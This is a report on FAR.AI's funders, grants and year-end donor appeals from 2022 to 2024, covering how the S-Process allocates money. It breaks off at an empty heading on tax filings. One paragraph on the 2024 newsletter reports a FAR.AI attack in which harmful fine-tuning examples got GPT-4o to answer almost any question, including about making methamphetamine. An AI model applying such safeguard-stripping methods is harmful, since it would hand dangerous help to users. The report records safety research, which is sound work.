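# FAR.AI's funders and fundraising updates, 2022–2024

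## What is FAR.AI, and how is a nonprofit like it funded?

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control as they become more capable. Its founders launched it in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.) Most of its funding comes from donations. From 2022 to 2024 its main funders were Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

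FAR.AI's work and legal form both changed considerably in its first two years. The organisation, or its forerunner, appears under several names in records of its early grants.

### A hiring service for safety researchers

*Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave et al., 2022) announced the Fund on 6 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. The Fund's four leaders were Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a doctorate at New York University; Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral candidates at UC Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral candidate at Columbia. They had noticed that academics and independent researchers often wanted more collaborators but had no institution to find and hire them, while many able people wanted to work on AI safety but lacked a first job in the field. The Fund would hire these newcomers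 to work on established researchers' projects.

The post mainly advertised jobs. Research engineers were offered 6- to 12-month contracts at $50 to $100 an hour to work on topics such as training language models from written feedback or finding weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than people. Communications specialists were offered freelance work helping researchers write up and present their results.

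FAR gave researchers this help for free and paid for it with donations, though the founders expected to bill heavy users at cost later. The founders were the first to benefit, and trials were under way in Jacob Steinhardt's group in Berkeley and David Krueger's in Cambridge. Donations in the summer of 2022 therefore funded a small technical team that worked mostly on the research agendas of Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi.

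Gleave and colleagues distinguished FAR from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an existing charity that helps university groups with operations. BERI mostly hires the people its partners ask for, whereas FAR planned to recruit, train and manage its own staff. If more researchers wanted help than FAR could serve, it would choose between them based on which agendas it thought most promising. This left room for FAR to set research priorities itself, which it soon began to do.

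By November 2023, FAR.AI was calling itself a research institute with a "diverse portfolio of research agendas" (*2023 Alignment Research Updates*). *What's New at FAR.AI*, published at the start of December, reported that it did most of its research in-house. It looked for projects too large for a lone academic and of little interest to companies. It had also taken on work that the launch post never mentioned. In March 2023 it opened FAR.Labs, a coworking space in downtown Berkeley, which *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* described as an investment in "operations and coordination" for the wider field. It also began to run events, including a workshop in New Orleans for machine-learning researchers and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of leading scientists that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened. Rent and conferences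 are costs that a hiring service does not have, and some donors chose to fund only one of these activities.

By then Gleave was chief executive and Karl Berzins was chief operating officer. Gleave had also seen grantmaking from a funder's side. He co-wrote *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a report on the grants of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had just received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF.

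### From sponsored project to charity

In the United States, a new project cannot easily take large charitable grants in its own name, because foundations give mostly to organisations that the tax authority, the IRS, recognises as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to these organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had the same preference. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) explains that SFF arranges grants to existing charities, and it redirects small projects that have no institutional home.

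Fiscal sponsorship is a common way round this. An established charity receives and administers the money for a project, so the project need not become a charity first. According to a presentation by the law firm Venable (2021), the main attractions are that foundations can give to the sponsor because it is a public charity, and that founders can find out whether their project is viable before they build an organisation around it. However, sponsors charge fees, and a project may lose some independence because the sponsor decides whether to fund it.

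FAR's sponsor for most of 2022 was Players Philanthropy Fund. Matt Stover, a former American football player, founded it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and it accepts tax-deductible donations for many kinds of charitable projects. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* lists the sponsor's services, including bookkeeping, a bank account for each project, and a place in its audit and Form 990, the yearly return in which a US charity reports its revenue, spending and assets. FAR's income and spending for most of 2022 therefore belong in the sponsor's return, together with those of its other projects.

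FAR's sponsorship did not allow it to hire employees directly, according to *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement from around the time of the launch. FAR could offer only a contractor's position, with a chance of employment once it became independent. The new manager's duties would include sending invoices to the sponsor, helping with grant applications and keeping donors informed. FAR then had the equivalent of six full-time staff and thought it could grow at least tenfold.

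FAR incorporated in October 2022 as FAR AI, Inc. and obtained its own 501(c)(3) status. It is unclear exactly when the IRS granted that status. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which copies a page from the news organisation ProPublica, lists the company as "Tax-exempt since Nov. 2020", but that date must be wrong because it is almost two years before the company existed. Funders could soon pay the company directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), which covers the second half of the year, already lists FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity for FAR's grant.

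Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants from American tax filings, lists two payments to the new company from its old sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, of $300,000 in 2022 and $486,933 in 2024. These were probably donations the sponsor had been holding for FAR. If so, adding them to the original grants would count the same money twice.

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy made grants in fields including farm animal welfare, global health and the risks of advanced AI. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and FAR.AI thanked it under that name in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

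The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, arranges for outside assessors to judge them, and helps donors decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, the charity FAR later compared itself with, which had received the money from Tallinn. In SFF's S-Process, several assessors called Recommenders each state how much another dollar to an applicant would be worth, and an algorithm turns their answers into grant amounts.

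Tallinn was the source of every grant on SFF's two published lists for 2022. Like other SFF funders, he could make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse. In those years, Tallinn's money and Moskovitz's reached FAR by separate routes. Moskovitz then joined Tallinn as a funder in SFF's 2026 round, and SFF recommended money from both of them for FAR.AI, among other organisations.

### A grant nine months before the launch

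Open Philanthropy's first grant to FAR dates from October 2021, although FAR introduced itself as a new organisation in July 2022. A change of name explains the discrepancy. Open Philanthropy's website listed a grant of $425,800 to the Fund for Alignment Research, led by Perez, for salaries and equipment. The money was for projects on misalignment in language models (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what people want of it), and Perez planned to hire four engineers. Good Ventures lists a grant with the same amount and description, but names the recipient as the "Language Model Safety Fund".

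It seems that Open Philanthropy backed a project of Perez's that later took the name Fund for Alignment Research, and that someone updated only one of the two websites. The date comes from a follow-up grant for the same line of work, which Open Philanthropy said followed its "October 2021 support".

Neither entry names the charity that received Open Philanthropy's first grant, but it may well have been Players Philanthropy Fund, which also sponsored FAR. This is an inference from a later grant. In its list for the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended a grant from Tallinn to Perez's project, the Language Model Safety Fund, with Players Philanthropy Fund as the receiving charity.

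FAR's two main funders thus supported the project from the start, one of them well before the public had heard of it. This partly explains how an organisation that seemed new could already have six staff and offer its services for free.

### How to read a grant record

The amount listed on a grant page is easier to interpret if you know what the recipient may spend the money on, who pays it, and over what period.

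A recipient may spend general support on any part of its work, but must spend a restricted grant on a specified purpose. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022) records $625,000 of general support, which FAR.AI could spend on salaries, rent or anything else within its mission. Open Philanthropy restricted a later grant of $645,750 to the research expenses of several alignment projects by independent researchers, with Perez as their mentor, so FAR.AI could not have used that money to furnish its coworking space.

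Open Philanthropy and SFF also "recommend" grants, which means they advise a funder to pay a certain amount. The money may come from a third party, often a charity that runs donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to such a charity, which then owns it, but the donor keeps the right to advise on where it goes. In late 2022, for instance, SFF recommended that Tallinn give FAR $524,000. Grantable lists neither Tallinn nor SFF as a payer, but it does list a payment of exactly $524,000 in 2022 from Founders Pledge Inc, a grantmaking charity that was running a donor-advised fund by 2024, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*. The two are almost certainly the same grant.

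Payers' names can also mislead. The $625,000 from Open Philanthropy matches a 2022 payment from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but only the amount connects the two, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps a donor-advised fund at that foundation. Recommended grants may also go unpaid. In its list for late 2022, SFF warned that some grants might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange.

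A grant's length also matters. Open Philanthropy's follow-up grant for Perez's language-model work was $463,693 over 18 months, or about $309,000 a year. Its 2024 general support grant covered three years, so FAR.AI could count on an average of one third of the total each year. Totals can also change after the award. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the general support grant in July 2025, according to the copy of the grant's description in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*.

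FAR.AI passes some of its funding on to other researchers or organisations as grants, which is called regranting. It is regranting $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One recipient is Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who is studying how AI systems with superhuman abilities fail. FAR.AI has also administered money for outside projects. On Manifund, a website where donors support individual proposals, Perez posted an appeal titled *4 different projects*. It requested money for computing for four research projects with 11 full-time collaborators from universities and a training programme, and named FAR as the organisation that would handle the funds. Such money can pass through FAR.AI's accounts without paying for its own staff or research, so high revenue in a given year doesn't necessarily mean that FAR.AI had much more to spend on itself.

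## What did Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give, and how did they decide?

Between October 2021 and the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended at least 15 grants to FAR.AI, and SFF recommended five. Open Philanthropy tied most of its money to particular projects, while SFF gave mostly general support. SFF gave much more than Open Philanthropy in 2023 but much less in 2024.

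Open Philanthropy published a short page for each grant. *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, for example, records $1.8 million for FAR.Futures, FAR.AI's programme of events and outreach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes one list for each grant round. FAR.AI appears in *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), in the list for the second half of that year (2023), and in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). FAR.AI acknowledges the largest grant, $12 million for regranting, on its page *Grantmaking*. The table also includes money from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest funder was Tallinn.

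| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $425,800 | Ethan Perez's language-model projects |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $463,693 over 18 months | Perez's language-model projects |
| Second half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $524,000 | General support |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $625,000 | General support |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | Interpretability research |
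| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $49,500 | Inverse Scaling Prize |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $280,000 | FAR.Labs |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,028,000 | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,063,000 | FAR.Labs |
| July 2023 | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $460,000 | General support |
| Probably August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Interpretable model design |
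| Late 2023 | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $166,500 | Alignment workshop |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $472,577 | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $404,000 | General support |
| January 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $645,750 | Projects mentored by Perez |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,160,000 over three years | General support |
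| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,800,000 over two years | FAR.Futures |
| 2024 | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $1,700,000 over three years | FAR.Labs |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $12,000,000 | Regranting |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,400,000, later recorded as $680,000 | Projects mentored by Perez |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $383,000 | General support |

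### Dates, revisions and omissions

Some of these months come from Open Philanthropy's notes on later grants, which often mention earlier support. For example, Good Ventures says the 2024 grant for FAR.Labs followed support in March 2023. The July 2024 grant for Perez's projects followed support in January 2024, which must be the $645,750 grant.

The date of the $100,000 grant is less certain, but it was probably August 2023. The grant came after December 2022, and no other known grant fits the August 2023 support that preceded the workshop grant. Open Philanthropy probably awarded the workshop grant in the autumn, since the workshop was to take place just before NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference held each December.

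Two of the 2024 amounts changed after the award. Open Philanthropy announced the July grant for Perez's projects at $2,400,000, but later records list it at $680,000. The reason is unclear. A total based on the original announcements would therefore include $1,720,000 from this grant that FAR.AI probably never received. Open Philanthropy also revised a general support grant in July 2025, but Good Ventures lists only the new figure, $2,160,000, so the size and direction of that change are unknown.

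The table leaves out three related awards. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, with FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity. FAR.AI was handling this money for another project, much as Players Philanthropy Fund had once done for FAR. The second award was $187,500 from Lightspeed Grants for the "Gleave Alignment Summit". SFF's list shows it in a separate row with the receiving charity still to be decided, so it is unclear whether the money reached FAR.AI. The third was SFF's early 2022 recommendation for Perez's Language Model Safety Fund, made before FAR launched under its present identity.

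### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's first grants to FAR.AI were small and funded specific projects. In December 2022 it gave $50,000 for research on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. FAR.AI did this work with Alex Tamkin, whom Open Philanthropy was already supporting through a fellowship. A follow-up grant of $100,000 paid for a more ambitious project led by Tamkin. According to Open Philanthropy, the project aimed to develop a neural network design that people could understand more easily than the transformer, the design behind leading language models.

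Open Philanthropy's $49,500 grant supported the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so exceptions are interesting. They may also reveal problems that will grow as developers scale up their systems.

Four grants funded Perez's work, from the $425,800 grant in 2021 to the reduced grant of July 2024. The first paid for Perez's team of engineers, but the two in 2024 were for independent researchers whom Perez mentored. The 2024 grants are therefore weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of FAR.AI's own research team.

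The $12 million for regranting required FAR.AI to choose other people's projects to fund. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI had limited capacity to evaluate proposals and would consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It planned to invite public proposals later. One of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that outperform people at games such as chess and Go.

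### How the S-Process works

SFF's method is more elaborate, and much better documented. The "S" stands for "simulation": the process simulates what would happen if a funder let different people decide where the money goes. Six Recommenders took part in each round that considered FAR.AI in 2022 and 2023, and twelve took part in 2024. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. Each Recommender studies the applications and writes a marginal value function for each one. This function gives the worth of one more dollar to the applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The value usually falls as the amount rises: the first $200,000 might keep a project alive, while the tenth $200,000 might add little.
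2. An algorithm goes round the Recommenders in turn. On each turn it assigns some money to whichever application that Recommender values most at that point.
3. The Recommenders meet to discuss the results. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many options as they like. They then revise their functions, and the algorithm recalculates the grants. This continues until the end of the last meeting.
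4. The funder writes similar functions for the Recommenders themselves, stating how much it values deferring to each of them. A Recommender whom the funder trusts more can direct more money.
5. The funder makes final adjustments and settles the amounts it intends to give.

For example, suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $300,000 in steps of $100,000. Ana scores the first, second and third $100,000 for applicant X at 10, 8 and 6, and scores everything else below 4. Ben thinks X is worthless, scores the first two steps for applicant Y at 9 and 5, and scores the first step for applicant Z at 7. All of Ana's money goes to X. Ben's first $100,000 goes to Y, his second to Z and his third to Y. X gets the largest grant, $300,000, although Ben would have given it nothing.

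The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its process to favour, in its words, things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that every Recommender is excited to fund. This helps unusual projects, which a committee looking for consensus might reject. It also means a large award is weak evidence of broad agreement.

SFF marks a grant with an asterisk if a Recommender wants to disown it publicly. In the 2024 round, the Charter Cities Institute received two asterisks. None of FAR.AI's grants has one, so no Recommender disliked them enough to disown them. However, a Recommender who thought FAR.AI was merely mediocre would have had little reason to ask for an asterisk.

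### The 2023 awards and Speculation Grants

FAR.AI's best round was the first half of 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was making recommendations for both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. SFF listed $2,028,000 for general support and $1,063,000 for FAR.Labs, without specifying which funder would pay. The total of $3,091,000 was about 15% of all the money on the list. Only the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received more, at $3,247,000.

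SFF had already paid part of this money as Speculation Grants, which it makes before a round ends so that applicants don't have to wait for the result. In total, an applicant gets the larger of the S-Process recommendation (*R*) and the Speculation Grant (*S*), so the amount still to pay is max(*R*, *S*) − *S*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,028,000 for FAR.AI's general support. This included a Speculation Grant of $170,000, so $1,858,000 remained to be paid. For FAR.Labs, the Speculation Grant was $380,000 and the remainder was $683,000. Because the recommendations already included the Speculation Grants, adding the two together would overstate FAR.AI's income from the round by $550,000.

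The rule can also leave an organisation with more than its recommended amount. In the same round, the Centre for the Governance of AI had a recommendation of $116,000 but had already been awarded a Speculation Grant of $315,000. It kept the $315,000 and got nothing further. The funder therefore takes a risk with Speculation Grants, since a sceptical panel cannot take them back.

In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed Grants ran its own process at the same time as SFF, with different Recommenders but many of the same applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid accidentally giving applicants too much, SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account in its own round.

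Lightspeed awarded FAR.AI $472,577, one of its largest grants, in a first tranche of $411,600 and a second of $60,977. SFF then recommended $404,000 from Tallinn. Unlike a Speculation Grant, the Lightspeed money was additional to SFF's figure, so the two awards total $876,577. SFF might well have recommended more if Lightspeed had given nothing.

### How the 2024 award adds up

In 2024 SFF divided its Recommenders into three tracks. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track. SFF also added a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose value functions were the equal-weighted average of everyone else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund broke FAR.AI's award down as follows:

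| Part of the round | Amount for FAR.AI |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $313,000 |
| Freedom Track | $11,000 |
| Fairness Track | $21,000 |
| Synthetic mean Recommender | $37,000 |
| Published total | $383,000 |

The four parts add up to $382,000, and SFF attributes small differences like this to rounding. FAR.AI had already received $20,000 of the total as a Speculation Grant, which left $363,000. The Speculation Grant also made FAR.AI eligible for all three tracks, as it did for every applicant that had one. Many applicants' Speculation Grants were only $10,000 or $20,000, so in this round the eligibility may have mattered more than the money.

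FAR.AI was one of only a few applicants to get money from every track and from the synthetic Recommender, although over 80% of its money came from the Main Track. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, got much more, $639,000, all from the Main Track. The breakdown gives some idea of how broad an applicant's support was, but it doesn't show how many Recommenders were in favour, since one enthusiastic Recommender could account for most of a track's award.

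No such breakdown exists for the $2,028,000 that FAR.AI received in 2023. SFF lets Recommenders publish their own inputs but does not require it. Several Recommenders may have thought highly of FAR.AI, or one may have thought very highly of it. Three of that round's six Recommenders allowed SFF to name them: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo, all of whom have written about the risks of AI.

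### What Open Philanthropy disclosed

Open Philanthropy's grant pages are much less informative about how it reached its decisions. The page for the $625,000 general support grant has three sentences of explanation, in which Open Philanthropy states the amount, describes FAR.AI as working to "incubate and accelerate research agendas" for trustworthy AI, and names the grant's focus area. It does not explain why it chose $625,000, what it expected FAR.AI to achieve or what doubts it had. The pages for the larger 2024 grants are no more informative.

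Neither funder published its reasons for backing FAR.AI in particular. SFF explained its method in detail but mostly gave general support, which reveals little about which parts of FAR.AI's work the Recommenders liked. Open Philanthropy didn't describe its method on its grant pages, but its restricted grants show what work it wanted to fund.

Open Philanthropy filed its 2022 and 2023 grants under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". In April 2024 it filed the new general support grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", along with the grants for FAR.Futures and FAR.Labs. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had come to value FAR.AI for helping other people work on AI safety as well as for its own research. It could also reflect a change in how Open Philanthropy divided work among its staff.

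### The two funders by year

The balance between the funders changed quickly, as the yearly award totals show. These totals use the reduced figure of $680,000 for the July 2024 grant and leave out Lightspeed Grants.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $425,800 | – |
| 2022 | $1,188,193 | $524,000 |
| 2023 | $1,006,500 | $3,495,000 |
| 2024 | $18,985,750 | $383,000 |

In 2023 SFF recommended about three and a half times as much as Open Philanthropy, or nearly four times as much if Lightspeed's grant to FAR.AI is included in SFF's total. SFF was also the main supporter of the FAR.Labs coworking space that year, with $1,063,000 compared with Open Philanthropy's $280,000. Open Philanthropy then committed $1.7 million to FAR.Labs in 2024.

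The 2024 figures make the reversal look larger than it was. Almost two thirds of Open Philanthropy's total was the $12 million for regranting, and another $1,325,750 was for projects that Perez mentored. The remaining $5,660,000 went to general support, FAR.Futures and FAR.Labs, and had to last two or three years. Spread evenly over those periods, it was about $2.2 million a year. That is nearly six times what SFF recommended in 2024, compared with the fiftyfold difference in the table.

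SFF recommended less for FAR.AI in 2024 even though its total, about $19 million, was close to the $20.5 million on its list for the first half of 2023. FAR.AI's share dropped from 15% to 2%. One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy had made its multi-year commitments in April, before SFF's round in the second half of the year. Recommenders in the S-Process consider what the next dollar would achieve, so one who knew about those commitments could have thought highly of FAR.AI and still concluded that other applicants needed the money more.

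## What did the yearly updates report, and what did they ask donors for?

FAR.AI published two year-end updates in this period, a blog post in December 2023 and a newsletter in December 2024. In both, it described its recent work and asked readers to donate. In 2023 it also said how many people it hoped to hire with the money, but it gave no such figure in 2024. Neither update included a budget or a fundraising target.

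FAR.AI seems not to have written a year-end update for 2022, when it was a few months old. It called the 2024 newsletter its "first edition", and the archive on *Join the FAR.AI Newsletter* lists nothing earlier.

### What FAR.AI reported in December 2023

*What's New at FAR.AI* divided the organisation's work into three "pillars": research, the FAR.Labs coworking space, and field building, which means bringing more people into AI safety and helping them find collaborators.

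FAR.AI had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff (rounded up to 12 in the summary), about twice its size at launch. Besides Gleave and Berzins, it had five technical staff, three people in operations and one and a half in communications. Fewer than half the staff were researchers or engineers, partly because the operations team also ran FAR.Labs and organised events.

The researchers had produced 13 papers since July 2022, which had appeared at conferences such as ICML, one of the main meetings on machine learning. FAR.AI wrote many of its papers with outside collaborators such as Alex Tamkin, so dividing 13 by five would not reliably show what another hire might achieve. FAR.AI had also built a computing cluster, codenamed "flamingo", for its own staff and partner organisations.

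FAR.Labs had about 40 members, most of them from four "anchor organizations". FAR.AI was probably one of the four, so the 40 seem to include some of its own staff. Other organizations in the building included MATS and a research group called AI Impacts. Members got desks, meals and a weekly seminar. In the post, FAR.AI directed applicants to a page with prices, but it didn't say how much of FAR.Labs' cost the fees covered or how much it needed from donors.

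FAR.AI reported two field-building events in 2023. It ran the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, an AI safety research centre at UC Berkeley. Scientists at the dialogue agreed on a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations. The other event was the New Orleans workshop for 140 machine-learning researchers. FAR.AI had also worked with Sage Futures on the AI Digest, a website that explains progress in language models to non-specialists.

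The website copy of *What's New at FAR.AI* is dated 1 December but describes the New Orleans workshop in the past tense. Gleave posted another copy three days later on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers, and it said FAR.AI would "soon be hosting" the workshop. Someone evidently revised the website copy after the event and kept the old date. One of the main figures in both copies is that FAR.AI had organised events for more than 160 researchers, but most of those people had not yet attended one when the forum copy appeared. Further down, the website copy gives a total of around 150 for the two events, without explaining the difference.

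### The case for several research agendas

FAR.AI's main argument for its research was that it would try several early-stage ideas and then put more people on those that did best. It said other safety organisations each bet on a single research direction.

This is reasonable, because nobody knew which approaches to AI safety would work, and a small trial costs much less than years of work on a dead end. But FAR.AI had five technical staff for three research areas, which is few for an organisation that wanted to carry out research "at scale". A portfolio also works only if someone closes the weaker projects, and FAR.AI did not name any agenda it had dropped or explain how it would decide which ones to expand.

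A companion post, *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, gives more detail on the three areas.

The first was the "science of robustness". A robust system keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to make it fail. FAR.AI said that engineers can calculate the stress on a bridge and add a safety margin, whereas AI developers mostly train a model and then test it to see what goes wrong. FAR.AI had already shown that Go programs far stronger than any human could lose to simple tricks. It now wanted to find out whether developers could remove this weakness, and whether language models become harder to attack as they grow.

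The second area, value alignment, was about teaching AI systems what people want. FAR.AI's researchers had developed a way to train a text-summarising model with only 100 samples of written feedback from people.

The third was model evaluation, which included testing a model's behaviour and studying its internal workings. The companion post describes results from some of Open Philanthropy's small grants in this area. The Inverse Scaling Prize found only a few tasks on which larger models did worse. Other researchers later found that performance on many of these tasks recovered in large enough models. This was good news for safety, though it made the problem look less urgent. Tamkin and Mohammad Taufeeque built networks that represent information with a limited set of discrete codes, which are easier for people to interpret. These networks performed only slightly worse than ordinary ones.

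### The request for up to five technical hires

FAR.AI made a three-sentence funding request near the end of *What's New at FAR.AI*, saying that extra money would help it grow faster. With the funding it had already secured, it would be "comfortable" adding one or two technical staff in the next 12 months, but it wanted to add up to five. The companion post repeats the request word for word.

FAR.AI was asking for money to grow rather than to survive. It already expected to keep its existing staff and hire at least one more person, and extra donations would pay for three or four further hires if it found suitable people. One or two hires would have enlarged the technical team by 20% to 40%, and five would have doubled it. The request also fitted the research strategy, because a team of five could not expand one project without taking people from another.

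FAR.AI did not state its budget, its reserves, the cost of a hire or the total it hoped to raise, so donors could not tell how much money it needed. Its 2022 job advertisements allow a rough estimate. It offered research engineers $50 to $100 an hour, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. At those rates, three or four people would cost $300,000 to $800,000 a year. The real figure was probably higher, because FAR.AI was especially keen to hire senior people, and new staff also need benefits, equipment and computing.

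It is also unclear which grants FAR.AI counted as "secured", because it did not name its funders. Lightspeed Grants and SFF together awarded it $876,577 from their rounds in the second half of 2023, enough to pay for four engineers for a year at the 2022 rates. If FAR.AI had already counted this money, it still had a gap to fill, but otherwise Tallinn may have been about to fill it. A small donor would have wanted to know which, since a donation achieves less if a large funder would otherwise have paid for the same hire.

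FAR.AI asked donors to fund only technical staff, although it was also recruiting communications specialists, running a coworking space (FAR.Labs) and planning more events. Someone who mainly wanted to support FAR.Labs could not tell from the post whether it needed money.

Other organisations gave donors more information. Nine days after Gleave's post, Clifton (2023) wrote in *Center on Long-Term Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Center, another AI safety nonprofit, hoped to raise $770,000 to meet its target budget for 2024. Donors could compare that sum with the Center's plans and later check whether the Center had reached its target, but they could do neither with FAR.AI's request.

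Neither the main post nor the research update received comments on the EA Forum or the related site LessWrong, so nobody asked FAR.AI for these details there. EA Forum's *FAR AI*, a page that collects posts about the organisation, shows 68 points for the main post and 14 for the research update. On LessWrong (2023), they received 41 and 18. The points show that some readers liked the posts, but not whether any of them donated.

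### Other information for donors

Donors could find little information about FAR.AI's accounts that winter. An early version of its page *Financials and Transparency* has a Form 990 only for 2022, with the next one due in mid-2024. The 2022 return covered at most three months because FAR.AI was a sponsored project for most of that year. The current page, *We are committed to transparency*, has returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but still no budget.

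Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, came closest to making a fuller case for donating to FAR.AI. In 2024, its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommended more funding for four organisations, one for each of the charity's priorities in AI, including FAR.AI for technical safety research.

In *FAR AI*, Founders Pledge reasoned that private companies invest less in safety research than in making their systems more capable because safety research benefits everyone. It credited FAR.AI with bringing Chinese and Western scientists together and with influencing research at major AI companies. It expected additional money to pay for more research on robustness, alignment and evaluation, and for more workshops and dialogues, whereas FAR.AI's own request was only for technical hires. Founders Pledge gave no sums either, and it referred readers to FAR.AI's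 December 2023 post for more information.

Large donors may have learned more in private. On its current donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, FAR.AI offers detailed reports on how it uses donations and invites donors to discuss what their money would achieve that would not happen otherwise. The page dates from late 2025 or after, so it is only indirect evidence of what FAR.AI did in 2023. Still, FAR.AI got most of its money from two funders, so it had less reason to put a full budget in a blog post than an organisation that relied on the public.

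### The 2024 newsletter

The second update, *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), is a newsletter with short summaries and links. FAR.AI released 12 papers that year, compared with 13 in its first 17 months. The counts may not be comparable, because the 13 had all appeared in peer-reviewed venues, while FAR.AI said only that it had "released" the 12.

The newsletter gives four research highlights, three of which continue work that FAR.AI had described as under way a year earlier. In these three, its researchers tried to defend Go programs against the attacks they had discovered, tested whether larger language models are more robust, and studied how a neural network learns to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The fourth was a new attack on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The researchers added harmful examples to the data used to customise the model, which got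 it to answer almost any question, including how to make methamphetamine. None of the highlights was about value alignment, one of the three main areas in 2023, although some of the other papers may have been.

FAR.AI held what it called its largest Alignment Workshops yet, in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area, but did not say how many people came. Two new staff members, Lindsay Murachver and Vael Gates, led this work. The newsletter also covers two International Dialogues on AI Safety, but these are weaker evidence of what a general donation to FAR.AI would pay for, because the Safe AI Forum, which had its own funding, organised them.

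FAR.Labs hosted over 1,000 visitor-days, including residencies and retreats, or about four visitors on an average working day. FAR.AI did not update its figure of 40 members, so it is unclear whether the space had grown.

FAR.AI asked in very general terms for year-end donations to help it "scale our research and programs", and for introductions to potential donors and grantmakers. It was also hiring research scientists, a human resources specialist and a business analyst, but did not say whether these jobs depended on new donations.

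| | December 2023 post | December 2024 newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 13 since July 2022 | 12 in 2024 |
| Staff | 11.5 full-time equivalents | Not stated |
| FAR.Labs | About 40 members | Over 1,000 visitor-days |
| Use of new donations | Up to five technical hires, instead of one or two | Expanding research and programmes |
| Amount needed | Not stated | Not stated |

The appeal may have been vaguer because FAR.AI needed small donations less by then. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy had awarded it general support averaging $720,000 a year, close to the top of the rough estimate for three or four engineers. The newsletter also had a different purpose, as FAR.AI wrote it partly to attract visitors, job applicants and board members.

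FAR.AI did not report in 2024 whether it had made the five hires. The next figure comes from January 2026, when it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it was growing from 15 researchers to more than 30. If "researchers" means roughly the same as "technical staff", the team had tripled in about two years. FAR.AI therefore eventually made well over five hires, but perhaps not within the 12 months it had hoped for.

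## What do the tax filings show, and how far did FAR.AI depend on a few funders?

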